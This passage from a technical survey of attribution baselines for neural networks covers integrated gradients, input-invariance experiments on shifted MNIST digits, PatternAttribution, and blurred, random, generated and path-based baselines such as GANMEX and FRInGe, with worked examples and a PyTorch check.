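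The user should compute the attributions first and then add them up, because replacing a group of inputs with a summary figure and attributing to that can give a very different answer. Sun and Sundararajan show this with an advertiser who buys two kinds of advertisement. Search advertisements go from \$1 to \$2 per click, with 100 clicks in both periods. Advertisements on other websites go from 1 cent to 2 cents per click, while their clicks rise from 100 to 10,000. Total spending rises from \$101 to \$400. Both prices doubled, but the overall cost per click fell from about 50 cents to about 4 cents, because nearly all the clicks are now the cheaper kind.

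With these figures, IG on total clicks and overall cost per click attributes about −\$2,397 to price and +\$2,696 to clicks. Applying IG to the four separate quantities and summing the results by type gives +\$150.50 for the two prices and +\$148.50 for the two click counts. Both calculations use the same initial and final states and total \$299, but they give the price effect opposite signs. Sun and Sundararajan consider the separate calculation more meaningful. It also seems preferable for an advertiser whose prices have all doubled, because the other calculation gives price a negative attribution.

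## Experiments that shift the input of an image classifier

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) made the effect of moving the origin widely known with an experiment on handwritten digits in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They added a constant to the images, adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same, and compared the attributions before and after. Several popular methods gave different attributions for the same prediction. In one case, the attribution for a digit showed a drawing of a cat.

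The paper proposes input invariance, the requirement that attributions should respond to a transformation of the input as the model does. If the model compensates for the transformation completely, the attributions should not change. This differs from implementation invariance, the older requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. The two networks in this experiment compute different functions, $f_2(x) = f_1(x - m)$, because the second expects shifted images. IG with a zero baseline can therefore fail input invariance while satisfying implementation invariance.

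### How the bias absorbs the shift

Before its nonlinearity, a neuron in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b_1$. If every image gets the same vector $m$ added to it, a new bias cancels the change:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m, \qquad w^\top(x + m) + b_2 = w^\top x + b_1 .$$

Each first-layer neuron then has the same value as before, and so does every neuron in the later layers. The weights stay the same, so the gradients with respect to the input are also the same. The entries of $m$ can differ from pixel to pixel, as long as $m$ is the same for every image.

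Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units for ten epochs on MNIST, a standard set of greyscale digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a copy with new biases that offset the shift in the input, so both networks have the same accuracy, 98.3%. Any difference in the attributions must come from the attribution method or its baseline. Because the algebra is exact, one small network is enough to establish which methods fail, but not how large the changes would be in other networks.

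### The uniform shift

The first shift subtracts 1 from every pixel, so the values run from −1 to 0 and zero means white instead of black. IG from a zero baseline gives no attribution to pixels that equal zero, so the black background gets none in the original encoding, while after the shift the white strokes get none and the background gets all of it. For a digit in pure black and white, no pixel can therefore have a nonzero attribution in both encodings. The same is true of gradient × input.

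The shift did not change the plain gradient. It also did not change IG from a black baseline, because Kindermans and colleagues fill that baseline with the smallest pixel value in the shifted dataset. The shift lowers this value from 0 to −1 and lowers the input pixels by the same amount, so the difference $x - x'$ stays the same.

They also tested deep Taylor decomposition, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that measures each neuron's inputs from a root point $x_0$ where $w^\top x_0 = 0$. Input $i$ gets the share

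$$\frac{w_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i})}{w^\top x}$$

of the neuron's relevance. With a root point of zero, this is LRP, which failed the test just as gradient × input did. With a root point learned from the data by a method called PatternAttribution, the heatmaps stayed the same.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting attributions (a later section relates this to baselines drawn from a Gaussian distribution). When the input was shifted, SmoothGrad failed the test because its attributions changed if it averaged gradient × input, LRP or IG from a zero baseline, but it passed if it averaged PatternAttribution or IG from a black baseline.

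### The checkerboard and the cat

The second shift adds an image of a checkerboard to every digit. The biases can compensate for this shift too, but it changes pixels by different amounts, so a baseline with one value for all pixels can't match it. Suppose the shift is −1 on half of the squares and 0 on the others. The smallest value in the shifted data is −1, so the "black" baseline is −1 everywhere. In the original encoding, this baseline is 0 on the shifted squares and −1, darker than any real pixel, on the others. Background pixels on the unshifted squares therefore differ from the baseline and can receive attribution, which makes the checkerboard visible in the heatmap.

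The black baseline fails here because it uses a single minimum taken over all pixels. Taking the minimum of each pixel separately over the training images would give the same black image for the original MNIST data. This baseline would pass all three tests because it would move with any constant shift of the data, since the minimum of $x_i + m_i$ is the minimum of $x_i$ plus $m_i$.

For the third shift, Kindermans and colleagues started from the explanation they wanted to see, a hand-drawn cat $\hat s$. After a shift, gradient × input gives $(x_i + m_i)\,\partial f_1/\partial x_i$ for each pixel. Setting this equal to $\hat s_i$ and solving for the shift gives

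$$m_i = \frac{\hat s_i}{\partial f_1(x)/\partial x_i} - x_i .$$

The researchers limited each $m_i$ to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Without the limit, the heatmap would have shown only the cat. They calculated the shift for one digit and for gradient × input, but the cat also appeared in the heatmaps from LRP and from IG with both baselines.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard | Cat |
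|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | unchanged | unchanged (derived) | unchanged (derived) |
| Gradient × input | changed | changed | changed |
| IG, zero baseline | changed | changed | changed |
| IG, black baseline | unchanged | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor, zero root point (LRP) | changed | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor, PatternAttribution | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SmoothGrad | as the method it averages | same, at equal noise (derived) | same, at equal noise (derived) |

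The entries marked "derived" follow from the algebra, because the paper shows the plain gradient and SmoothGrad only for the uniform shift.

Anyone can see that a cat doesn't belong in the explanation of a digit. Kindermans and colleagues are more worried about audio and language models, where people can't check an explanation by looking at it. The same problem applies to tables of numbers. If a shift moved blood pressure from fifth place to first when a patient's features were ranked by attribution, the result would not look odd.

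### PatternAttribution

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) introduces PatternAttribution, starting from a linear model with two features, $x_1 = y + \varepsilon$ and $x_2 = \varepsilon$, where $y$ is the quantity to predict and $\varepsilon$ is an unrelated disturbance. The best weights are $(1, -1)$, because $x_1 - x_2 = y$. The second feature contains no information about $y$, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first feature's because subtracting it cancels the disturbance. With $y = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, gradient × input attributes 2.5 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$.

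PatternAttribution instead estimates which part of the input varies with the output. For a linear model, the direction of this variation is the pattern

$$p = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{w^\top \mathrm{cov}[x, y]},$$

and feature $i$ gets the attribution $w_i\,p_i\,y$. In the example, $x_1$ varies with $y$ and $x_2$ does not, so $p = (1, 0)$ and the attributions are 0.5 and 0.

To check the formula against a change of units and origin, let $\tilde x_i = a_i x_i + t_i$. Adding a constant doesn't affect a covariance, so $t_i$ drops out. The scale factor multiplies the covariance of feature $i$ by $a_i$ and divides its weight by $a_i$, so the denominator stays the same and

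$$\tilde w_i\,\tilde p_i\,y = \frac{w_i}{a_i}\,(a_i\,p_i)\,y = w_i\,p_i\,y .$$

The linear formula therefore gives the same attributions after both shifts and rescaling. This holds for each feature separately, so a checkerboard can't change the result. An old pattern still works after a shift, but after a rescaling the user has to estimate the pattern again from the converted data, or every attribution will be divided by $a_i$. This mistake is easy to make with stored patterns, which the code in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) passes to the method together with the network.

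The formula for neurons followed by a ReLU is less safe. It averages over the cases where the neuron is active, written $\mathbb{E}_+$:

$$p_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big)} .$$

Adding $t$ to the inputs adds $t\,(\mathbb{E}_+[y] - \mathbb{E}[y])$ to the numerator. This term is generally not zero, because the average output is higher over active cases than over all cases. In the two-feature example, let $y$ be uniform between −1 and 1 and let $\varepsilon$ average zero. The formula then gives the whole output to the first feature, which is correct. If we lower $x_2$ by 1 and adjust the bias, the formula gives 40% to the first feature and 60% to the second.

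Both 2017 papers print the formula this way. Replacing $\mathbb{E}[y]$ with $\mathbb{E}_+[y]$ turns the numerator into a covariance over the active cases and removes the problem. The identical heatmaps in the experiment would be expected if the code used this version or reused patterns from before the shift.

Even a method that is exactly invariant can give poor explanations. *Learning how to explain neural networks* also reports a test on the image classifier VGG-16 that blanks out patches in order of attribution and records how quickly the prediction weakens. The ReLU version did best by a large margin, while the linear formula, which is invariant to any shift, did quite poorly.

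### Why normalisation helps only with known shifts

Kindermans and colleagues note that many of the failing methods would have passed if the data had first gone through a normalisation that undoes the shift. Suppose preprocessing subtracts each pixel's average over the dataset, $\bar x_i$, and the user computes attributions on the result. A constant shift then cancels:

$$(x_i + m_i) - (\bar x_i + m_i) = x_i - \bar x_i .$$

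Gradient × input and IG from zero would both pass the three tests, with the average image as their baseline.

Normalisation cancels a shift only if it subtracts the right averages. A single average over all pixels, or one per colour channel as is common for photographs, removes the uniform shift but leaves the checkerboard. The averages also have to come from the shifted data. If a pretrained model subtracts averages stored from the unshifted data, the shift remains. Subtracting averages also can't undo a logarithm. Choosing a normalisation therefore requires knowing what kind of transformation to expect, and the paper calls this "far from a systematic treatment" of the problem.

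### Is the user at fault?

The experiment keeps the zero baseline at zero while the images and the model change. This could be considered the user's mistake, since affine scale invariance (ASI) covers IG only if the user shifts the baseline too. Tan (2022) makes this objection in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, arguing that the comparison is unfair because the black baseline moves with the data and the zero baseline does not. In a replication on MNIST with a uniform shift of 0.5, Tan moved the zero baseline by the same amount and got the original heatmap back.

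Tan also reports that this did not work for a cross-shaped shift, even with the baseline moved. That contradicts the derivation, which holds for each pixel separately. Tan attributes the failure to how uncertain the model's predictions are for images of a single grey level. But a cross-shaped shift puts a cross on such images, so looking only at single-grey images misses the shifted versions of the originals. IG's path from the shifted baseline to the shifted digit still exists and gives the same attributions. An error in adjusting the biases or the baseline seems a more likely cause.

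The objection successfully defends IG's formula, but not gradient × input or LRP, which have a built-in zero that the user can't change. It also depends on users choosing their baselines deliberately, and many just accept the software's default. ReX, a tool that finds small sets of pixels sufficient for a classification, replaces the remaining pixels with 0 by default. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, claim that explanations of this kind are input invariant, provided that the replacement values shift with the data. Their own experiments use the default of 0, which does not shift with the data.

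The experiment is best read as a test of the attribution method together with the rule for choosing its baseline. "Use zeros" is such a rule, whether a person or a program applies it, and it fails the test.

### Extensions to other gradients

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) applies the same idea to gradients with respect to a network's weights. In a transformer, multiplying an attention head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant changes the gradients for those weights but not the network's outputs. Kim proves that such rescalings can put the heads in any order of gradient size.

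This matters when engineers use gradient size to decide which heads to remove. When Kim rescaled a text classifier this way, four of the 22 heads selected for pruning changed. The two versions made identical predictions before pruning, but afterward one had an accuracy of 50.92% and the other 94.84%. This rescaling doesn't affect attributions to the input, because the network still computes the same function of its input. Shifting the input itself can still change them.

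Not all researchers require input invariance. The survey by Sarpong and Commey lists implementation invariance among its axioms but not input invariance, while Quantus, a Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes a ready-made test for input invariance.

### Running the test

The test in Quantus shifts the data by −1 unless told otherwise, adjusts the first-layer bias and checks that the attributions stay the same. It only supports adding the same value to every feature. A baseline filled with the dataset's minimum can therefore pass it and still fail on a checkerboard. A stricter test uses a different shift for each feature and takes only a few lines. For a PyTorch model whose first layer is fully connected:

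```python
shifted = copy.deepcopy(model)
with torch.no_grad():
    shifted[0].bias -= shifted[0].weight @ m

assert torch.allclose(model(x), shifted(x + m), atol=1e-4)

before = explain(model, x, baseline_rule(data))
after = explain(shifted, x + m, baseline_rule(data + m))
print((before - after).abs().max())
```

Here `m` holds one shift per feature, each about as large as the feature's usual spread, and `explain` and `baseline_rule` stand for the user's own functions. The result should be zero up to rounding error. Comparing the numbers is better than comparing the heatmaps, because plotting software often rescales each image and can hide a difference.

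Kim also treats a comparison as invalid unless the predictions agree. The plain gradient is a useful second control because it must be the same too. If it differs, the user has adjusted the bias incorrectly.

This control casts doubt on one set of published scores. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured invariance to constant shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They used a rank correlation, which equals 1 for identical maps. The plain gradient scored 0.50 and SmoothGrad about 0.59. If they had adjusted the biases and left the weights unchanged, the plain gradient would have scored 1. The low score would make sense if they had trained a second network on the shifted data, which is a different experiment.

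Methods that use random numbers need the same random seed and the same amount of noise in both runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend setting SmoothGrad's noise according to the dataset's maximum minus its mean. A uniform shift doesn't change this difference, but a checkerboard shift can, and then even SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient can fail the test.

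## Constant, blurred, random and optimised baselines

Instead of averaging over the training data, a user can fix the baseline in advance, compute it from the input, draw it at random, or search for it with an algorithm. Each rule relies on a guess about what an absent feature looks like. Many of the rules use the input or the model as well as the dataset, so a test for equivariance has to convert the input and the model too.

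### Constant values

Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image partly because image classifiers usually give it a score near zero. Random noise contains no objects either, but they suggested that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that both images are outliers for a trained model. A score near zero may then reflect how the network handles unusual inputs more than the absence of objects.

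The better-known problem is colour blindness, where any pixel that has the baseline's colour gets zero attribution. A photograph in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this problem in the black parts of a killer whale. Switching to another constant colour only changes which pixels are affected. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) describes the same bias as a matter of degree: on a scale from 0 to 255, a black baseline multiplies a white pixel's gradient by 255 and a nearly black pixel's gradient by almost nothing.

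Integrated gradients (IG) with a black baseline gives no attribution to black pixels. This is partly intentional, since a method shouldn't highlight features that are missing, but black rarely means only "missing". Even on MNIST, where black is the background, the blank centre of a 0 is evidence that the digit is not an 8.

The blood-sugar example has the same structure, and it affects more than just the patient whose reading is exactly zero. Suppose a model's risk score is $\max(0, 1 - g/70)$, where $g$ is blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre. Because blood sugar is the only feature, its attribution is the whole difference between the scores at the input and the baseline.

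| Blood sugar | Risk score | Attribution, baseline 0 | Attribution, baseline 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 35 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With a baseline of zero, a dangerously low blood glucose reading of 35 mg/dL appears to protect the patient. It is protective compared with a reading of 0, but no doctor would ask for that comparison. Converting the readings to millimoles per litre does not expose the mistake, because rescaling leaves zero at zero. The baseline is wrong because a reading of zero means that the blood contains no glucose, which is different from having no reading.

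One remedy for colour blindness is to run IG from a black and from a white image and average the results. No pixel matches both baselines. In a linear model with weights $w_i$ and pixels from 0 to 1, however, the average is

$$\tfrac12\,w_i(x_i - 0) + \tfrac12\,w_i(x_i - 1) = w_i\big(x_i - \tfrac12\big),$$

which is IG from a single mid-grey image. Now the grey pixels get nothing. In a nonlinear network, a mid-grey pixel gets credit only insofar as its average gradient differs between the two paths. The Distill article also asks which colours one should average and why, and black and white have no obvious claim beyond being the ends of the scale.

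A fixed constant baseline can't be equivariant, as shown earlier, although zero is unchanged by pure rescaling. A fixed pair of numbers isn't equivariant either, but a pair made from each feature's minimum and maximum in the training data is. A negative scale factor swaps the minimum and maximum, which doesn't change the average of the attributions from the two baselines.

### Where zero has a special standing

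After standardisation, zero is the mean of the data, which the next section covers. Zero also has a special role in networks without bias terms. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, build such networks by removing the bias from every layer of an ordinary one. Multiplying the input of a ReLU network of this kind by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every neuron's value by $\alpha$, and so $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$. Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient is the same at every point $\alpha x$ on the line from zero to the input. The average gradient is therefore the gradient at the input, and

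$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, 0) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × input is exact here, and IG needs only one backward pass. Their result also covers functions with $F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x)$, for which IG is gradient × input divided by $k$. The product $x_1 x_2$ from the first section has $k = 2$, so IG gave 3 and 3, half of the 6 and 6 from gradient × input.

In a bias-free classifier, every class scores exactly 0 at the zero input. Attributions relative to a zero baseline therefore add up to $F(x)$, and a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, makes all classes equally likely at that baseline. This is a better argument for zero than the observation that black images tend to score low, because it follows from the network's structure. The origin is also not arbitrary for these networks, because compensating for a shift of the data requires a bias in the first layer,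 and the network is then no longer bias-free.

The argument does not cure colour blindness, nor does it extend to a network already trained with biases, because deleting them changes its predictions.

### Baselines made from the input

A constant-colour baseline gives zero attribution to pixels of its own colour. The maximum-distance baseline avoids this by assigning each pixel the valid value farthest from its own. With pixels from 0 to 1, it sets light pixels to 0 and dark ones to 1, so every pixel differs from its baseline by at least ½. But the result is a harsh negative of the photograph in which one can often still recognise the object, so the Distill article rejects it as a model of missing information. The baseline also jumps at the midpoint. Two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.49 and 0.51 have baselines of 1 and 0, so if their average gradients are equal, their attributions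 have opposite signs.

The maximum-distance rule is equivariant if the limits of the valid range are converted along with the data, because a change of units can't alter which end of a feature's range is farther from the input. If the limits are hard-coded as 0 and 1, the rule is no longer equivariant.

Deng and colleagues consider a different fix, the baseline $x + c$, which is equally far from the input in every feature. They note that such a uniform change usually has little effect on the output, so there is little to attribute. Equal distance also depends on the units. For a small $c$, the attribution of feature $i$ is about $-c\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so ranking the features by size gives the same order as the plain gradient. Shifting the data has no effect, but in the weather example, switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit again reverses the ranking.

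#### Blur

Blurring the image gives a baseline that lacks fine detail but keeps the overall layout. Fong and Vedaldi used blurring to represent deleted parts of an image, and the Distill article uses a blurred image as an IG baseline. People find this intuitive because we see a blurred photograph when information is missing.

A blurred baseline gives most attribution to edges. If a row of pixels changes from black to white (0, 0, 1, 1) and continues in the same colours on both sides, replacing each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's gives 0, ¼, ¾, 1. Only the two pixels at the edge differ from their baselines. For the same reason, the interior of a large, evenly coloured object gets no attribution, even if the classifier uses its colour. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) found this with a classifier that separates apples from oranges. They expected colour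 to matter most because both fruits are round, but heatmaps from a blurred baseline highlighted the outlines.

Blurring, written $B$, is a weighted average, so it acts on a shift $m$ separately:

$$B(x + m) = B(x) + B(m).$$

The rule is equivariant to the shift only if $B(m) = m$. A uniform shift meets this condition, and so does a steady ramp in brightness, away from the borders, if the blur is symmetric. A checkerboard shift that alternates between −1 and 0 from pixel to pixel does not, because the three-pixel blur turns it into −½ everywhere. The differences $x_i - x'_i$ then change by −½ and +½ in turn. These changes are twice as large as the differences at the edge in the example above, so the checkerboard would dominate the heatmap. Rescaling is harmless if all the pixels that the blur mixes are scaled by the same factor, as when someone changes the contrast of a whole image.

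Even under a uniform shift, invariance fails near the border if the software pads the image with zeros before blurring. A blurred baseline also makes sense only for data whose features have a meaningful spatial or temporal arrangement. Blurring a row of laboratory values, for example, would average glucose with sodium.

### Random baselines

A uniform noise baseline draws each pixel independently from the valid range, treating an absent pixel as equally likely to have any value. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* says this baseline produces less noisy attribution maps than a black one, although the paper's objection to using unfamiliar images as baselines still applies.

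A single random draw gives almost no attribution to pixels whose values happen to be close to the baseline. For a mid-range pixel, the baseline falls within 0.05 of its value about one time in ten. In a 224 × 224 greyscale image, this can suppress around 5,000 pixels, and another draw would suppress a different set. The Distill article therefore recommends averaging over many draws. Averaging removes the speckle, but the average baseline value is ½, so in a linear model the averaged attributions are again those from mid-grey. The rule is equivariant if the range converts with the data, meaning that the same random draw gives the converted baseline.

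#### Gaussian noise around the input

The Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the input itself, $x' = x + \varepsilon$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for every pixel. An absent feature is then one whose value we know only roughly. The difference from the baseline is $x_i - x'_i = -\varepsilon_i$, so averaging over draws and over the path gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

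The Distill article prints this with $\varepsilon_i$ instead of $-\varepsilon_i$. That reverses the signs, but its heatmaps show absolute values, so the slip doesn't affect them.

For a linear model, the formula gives every feature an attribution of zero. The derivative is a constant $w_i$, and the average of $-\varepsilon_i w_i$ is zero because the baseline lies above the input as often as below it. With a finite number of draws $k$, the estimate has a sampling error with a typical size of $\sigma|w_i|/\sqrt{k}$. A heatmap of absolute values therefore looks rather like a noisy map of the gradient, although the quantity it estimates is zero everywhere.

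In a curved model, the average for small $\sigma$ is about

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i^2},$$

so the method measures how sharply the output bends with each feature. This is a legitimate quantity, but hardly what a user expects from an attribution.

Cutting the noise off at the ends of the pixel range means that a black pixel's baseline can only be lighter than the pixel, so very dark and very light pixels receive some attribution even in a linear model. The Distill article observes that a truncated Gaussian approaches uniform noise as $\sigma$ grows. This requires redrawing values that fall outside the range. Clipping them instead turns nearly every pixel black or white when the noise is very wide.

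#### The link to SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad applied to gradient × input averages

$$(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The Distill article notes that SmoothGrad's formula is close to the Gaussian baseline's. SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient by $x_i + \varepsilon_i$, while the Gaussian baseline method multiplies it by the noise alone. SmoothGrad also evaluates the gradient with the full noise added, rather than at points all along the path as the baseline method does.

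The formulas look alike, but the extra $x_i$ changes the attributions. In a linear model, SmoothGrad gives $w_i x_i$, the same as gradient × input with its built-in zero baseline, while the Gaussian baseline gives zero. The extra $x_i$ is also why SmoothGrad failed in the shifted-digit experiment, as gradient × input did. Describing SmoothGrad as IG with a Gaussian baseline would wrongly suggest that it doesn't depend on the origin.

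The article offers a possible explanation for why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a network can rely on one and ignore the rest. Independent noise breaks this correlation, which spreads the attribution across the pixels. Deng and colleagues add that averaging evens out the differences between features only if the noise is narrow, which they suggest may be why small amounts of noise work in practice but large amounts don't.

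Shifting the data leaves the Gaussian rule unaffected, because the noise moves with the input. Rescaling feature $i$ by $a_i$ requires noise with a standard deviation of $a_i\sigma$. If the user keeps the old $\sigma$, the second derivative in the curvature formula is divided by $a_i^2$, so converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides its attribution by 3.24. Setting each feature's noise to a fixed fraction of its standard deviation in the training data avoids this.

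### Nearest examples and generated images

An algorithm can also search for a baseline that meets some criterion, such as being the closest case that the model would classify differently. Bach and colleagues used the nearest training example of another class, measured by Euclidean distance from the input.

"Nearest" depends on units whenever the features have different ones. Take the weather model again, at 10 °C and 40% humidity, and suppose that it calls any day with a score above 36 uncomfortable. The training data contain two such days:

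| Candidate | Distance with Celsius | Distance with Fahrenheit | Attribution: temperature, humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 °C, 40% | 4 | 7.2 | −4, 0 |
| 10 °C, 45% | 5 | 5 | 0, −3 |

Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit makes the second day nearer than the first, which moves all the attribution from temperature to humidity. Converting the selected baseline correctly does not prevent this, because the search picks a different day. Adding a constant to a feature does not affect the choice, since the constant cancels in the distance. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before measuring distance makes the rule equivariant.

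Image pixels share a unit, so the more common problem with images is that even the nearest example is too different from the input. Shih and colleagues found that most nearest neighbours differed from the input in many irrelevant ways, and that these differences showed up in the heatmaps. Their method, GANMEX, generates a closer image to use as the baseline. It is meant for what they call one-vs-one explanations, such as why a picture shows an apple and not an orange. A zero baseline works poorly for these explanations because the orange score may stay close to zero all the way from the black image to the apple, in which case subtracting the two classes' attributions adds almost nothing about oranges.

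GANMEX adapts StarGAN, a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones:

1. The generator takes the input and a target class and produces a candidate baseline.
2. The discriminator estimates whether the candidate looks real.
3. The classifier under study, with its weights frozen, estimates whether the candidate belongs to the target class.
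4. The training loss combines these two judgements with the sum of absolute pixel differences between input and candidate. A further term rewards the generator for recovering the original when it translates the candidate back.
5. After training, the generator supplies a baseline for each input, and IG or DeepLIFT runs as usual.

The similarity term is needed to stop the generator from changing features unrelated to the class. On a version of MNIST with randomly coloured digits, generators trained without it could turn a red digit into a green one, and the heatmap would then assign importance to colour. The return translation doesn't prevent this, because a generator that swaps red and green in both directions recovers the original perfectly. The frozen classifier also matters. A separately trained generator produced similar baselines, but its heatmaps changed little when Shih and colleagues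 replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers.

The main numerical test used photographs with objects pasted onto scenes. The attribution should fall on whichever part, object or scene, differs between the two classes. The score is the average attribution per pixel in the shared area divided by the average in the differing area, so a lower score is better.

| Baseline for IG | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
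|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training example | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best on both. But when the classes differed only in scene, even its attributions were slightly stronger on the object the classes shared. Using random training images of the target class as baselines takes much less compute and scored 0.610 and 1.074. The quality of the generated baselines also depended on the number of classes, the number of images per class and the image size.

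GANMEX's distance term depends on units, as the nearest example does. Using the same unit for every pixel does not fully solve the problem here, because the loss adds the distance to terms that have no units. Storing pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 makes the distance 255 times as large, so the generator would hardly change the image unless the user reduced the weight of that term.

### Adversarial and local paths

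Sundararajan and colleagues warned against using adversarial examples as baselines, meaning inputs with imperceptible changes that alter the prediction. Adversarial gradient integration (AGI), by Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), uses such examples. It picks another class, moves the image step by step in the direction that increases the model's score for that class, and integrates the gradients along this path. The user doesn't have to choose an input to represent the absence of features, because the model's decision boundary determines the comparison.

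Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), tested AGI with 20 steps and one random target class per image. On the VGG-16 classifier, AGI scored 0.484 on the insertion test, compared with 0.425 for IG with a black baseline. The test measures how quickly the model's output recovers as the top-ranked pixels return to the image. AGI's higher score doesn't remove the original worry, because its endpoint may still look exactly like the input.

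The direction of steepest ascent depends on units. Rescaling feature $i$ by $a_i$ divides its derivative by $a_i$, and converting the resulting step back to the old units divides it by $a_i$ again. A search in Fahrenheit therefore moves the temperature less than a third as far as one in Celsius. Many attacks use only the sign of each derivative and move every feature by the same number of units, so their steps also depend on the units chosen.

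Yang and colleagues propose references that resemble the input in the eyes of the model. They start from a piecewise-linear function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1. With a zero baseline, IG gives 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$ but 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$. They call this misleading, because both points lie where the first feature has three times the weight of the second. Their remedy, local path integration, works as follows:

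1. Run the training images through the model and record the class scores before the softmax.
2. Group the images into clusters with similar scores, nine for VGG-16 and seven for the classifier ResNet-34.
3. Divide each cluster further, keep the image nearest to the centre of each part, and weight it by that part's share of the cluster.
4. Find the cluster of the new input, draw references from it, and average the attributions.

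The argument for this is incomplete because staying in one linear region fixes the weights at 3 and 1, but IG still multiplies them by the distances from the reference. At $(4, 4)$, a reference of $(2, 3.9)$ gives attributions of 6 and 0.1, and a reference of $(3.9, 2)$ gives 0.3 and 2. The ratio is 3 to 1 only if the two distances are equal. The method is also only loosely "local", since it divides 1,000 ImageNet classes among nine clusters.

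Over 50,000 images, local path integration had the best insertion scores on both networks, 0.487 on VGG-16 and 0.547 on ResNet-34, although it led AGI by only 0.003 on VGG-16. In the reverse test, which removes pixels, the plain gradient scored better than local path integration on ResNet-34.

This method handles equivariance better than the other searches because it measures distance between outputs. A correctly converted model gives every training image the same scores as before, so the clusters contain the same images, converted like the rest of the data. The rule is therefore equivariant under any shift or rescaling of the inputs. The scores are still partly arbitrary, because adding the same number to all of an image's scores leaves its probabilities unchanged but can move the image to another cluster.

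### FRInGe

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define absence entirely by the model's prediction: no information means equal probability for every class. Tan's maximum-entropy baseline starts from the same idea. FRInGe also uses the predictions to plan the path:

1. Compute the class probabilities for the input, and set equal probabilities as the target.
2. Take the square root of each probability. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so the input's prediction and the target become two points on a sphere. Join them by the shortest arc and mark waypoints along it.
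3. Change the image so that its prediction moves towards the next waypoint, favouring smooth changes over speckled ones.
4. Limit each step, so that neither the prediction nor the image changes too much at once.
5. Repeat for every waypoint, adding up the gradient of the explained class's score times the change in each pixel. The last image serves as the baseline.

The smoothing mattered. In an example that used plain gradient steps and no smoothing, the model's uncertainty rose substantially while the image still looked much like the original. This is the adversarial problem again, since an image can still contain information when the model's prediction does not.

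Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten existing methods on six ImageNet classifiers. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the classifiers by an insertion score that also measures whether attribution sizes match changes in the model's confidence. On the standard insertion and deletion scores, a method that integrates over progressively blurred images was the best of the existing methods. FRInGe took between 4.7 and 22.3 times as long as IG with 300 steps. On ResNet-18, it took 55 seconds per image, while IG took 2.9. A simplified version that distinguishes only the explained class from all others avoids the most computationally demanding calculations.

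FRInGe doesn't always reach its target, a prediction spread evenly across all 1,000 classes. On ResNet-50, even without the limit on changes to the image, the final prediction was on average about as spread out as an even split among 90 classes. The limit tends to widen this gap. With the limit, the attributions on ResNet-50 also missed the actual change in output by 42% on average, compared with 1% on ResNet-18. Both the spread of the final prediction and the error in the attributions are worth checking when using the method.

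Its target is free of units, but its steps are not. The step $v$ solves, leaving the smoothing aside,

$$(G + \lambda I)\,v = g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the distance to the waypoint, $G$ measures how strongly the prediction reacts to each change of the input, and $\lambda$ is a small damping constant. With $\lambda = 0$, rescaling the data by $D$ would simply turn a solution $v$ into $Dv$, as equivariance requires. With damping, the new step, converted back to the old units, solves

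$$(G + \lambda D^2)\,v = g,$$

so a feature in small units, with a large $a_i$, meets more resistance. Users can't just drop the damping. With 1,000 classes, $G$ registers changes in at most 999 directions, while a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the equation without damping has no unique solution. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the damping, the smoothing and the limit on image changes make the path depend on how the data are represented. The smoothing also makes it sensitive to shifts with fine detail, such as a checkerboard.

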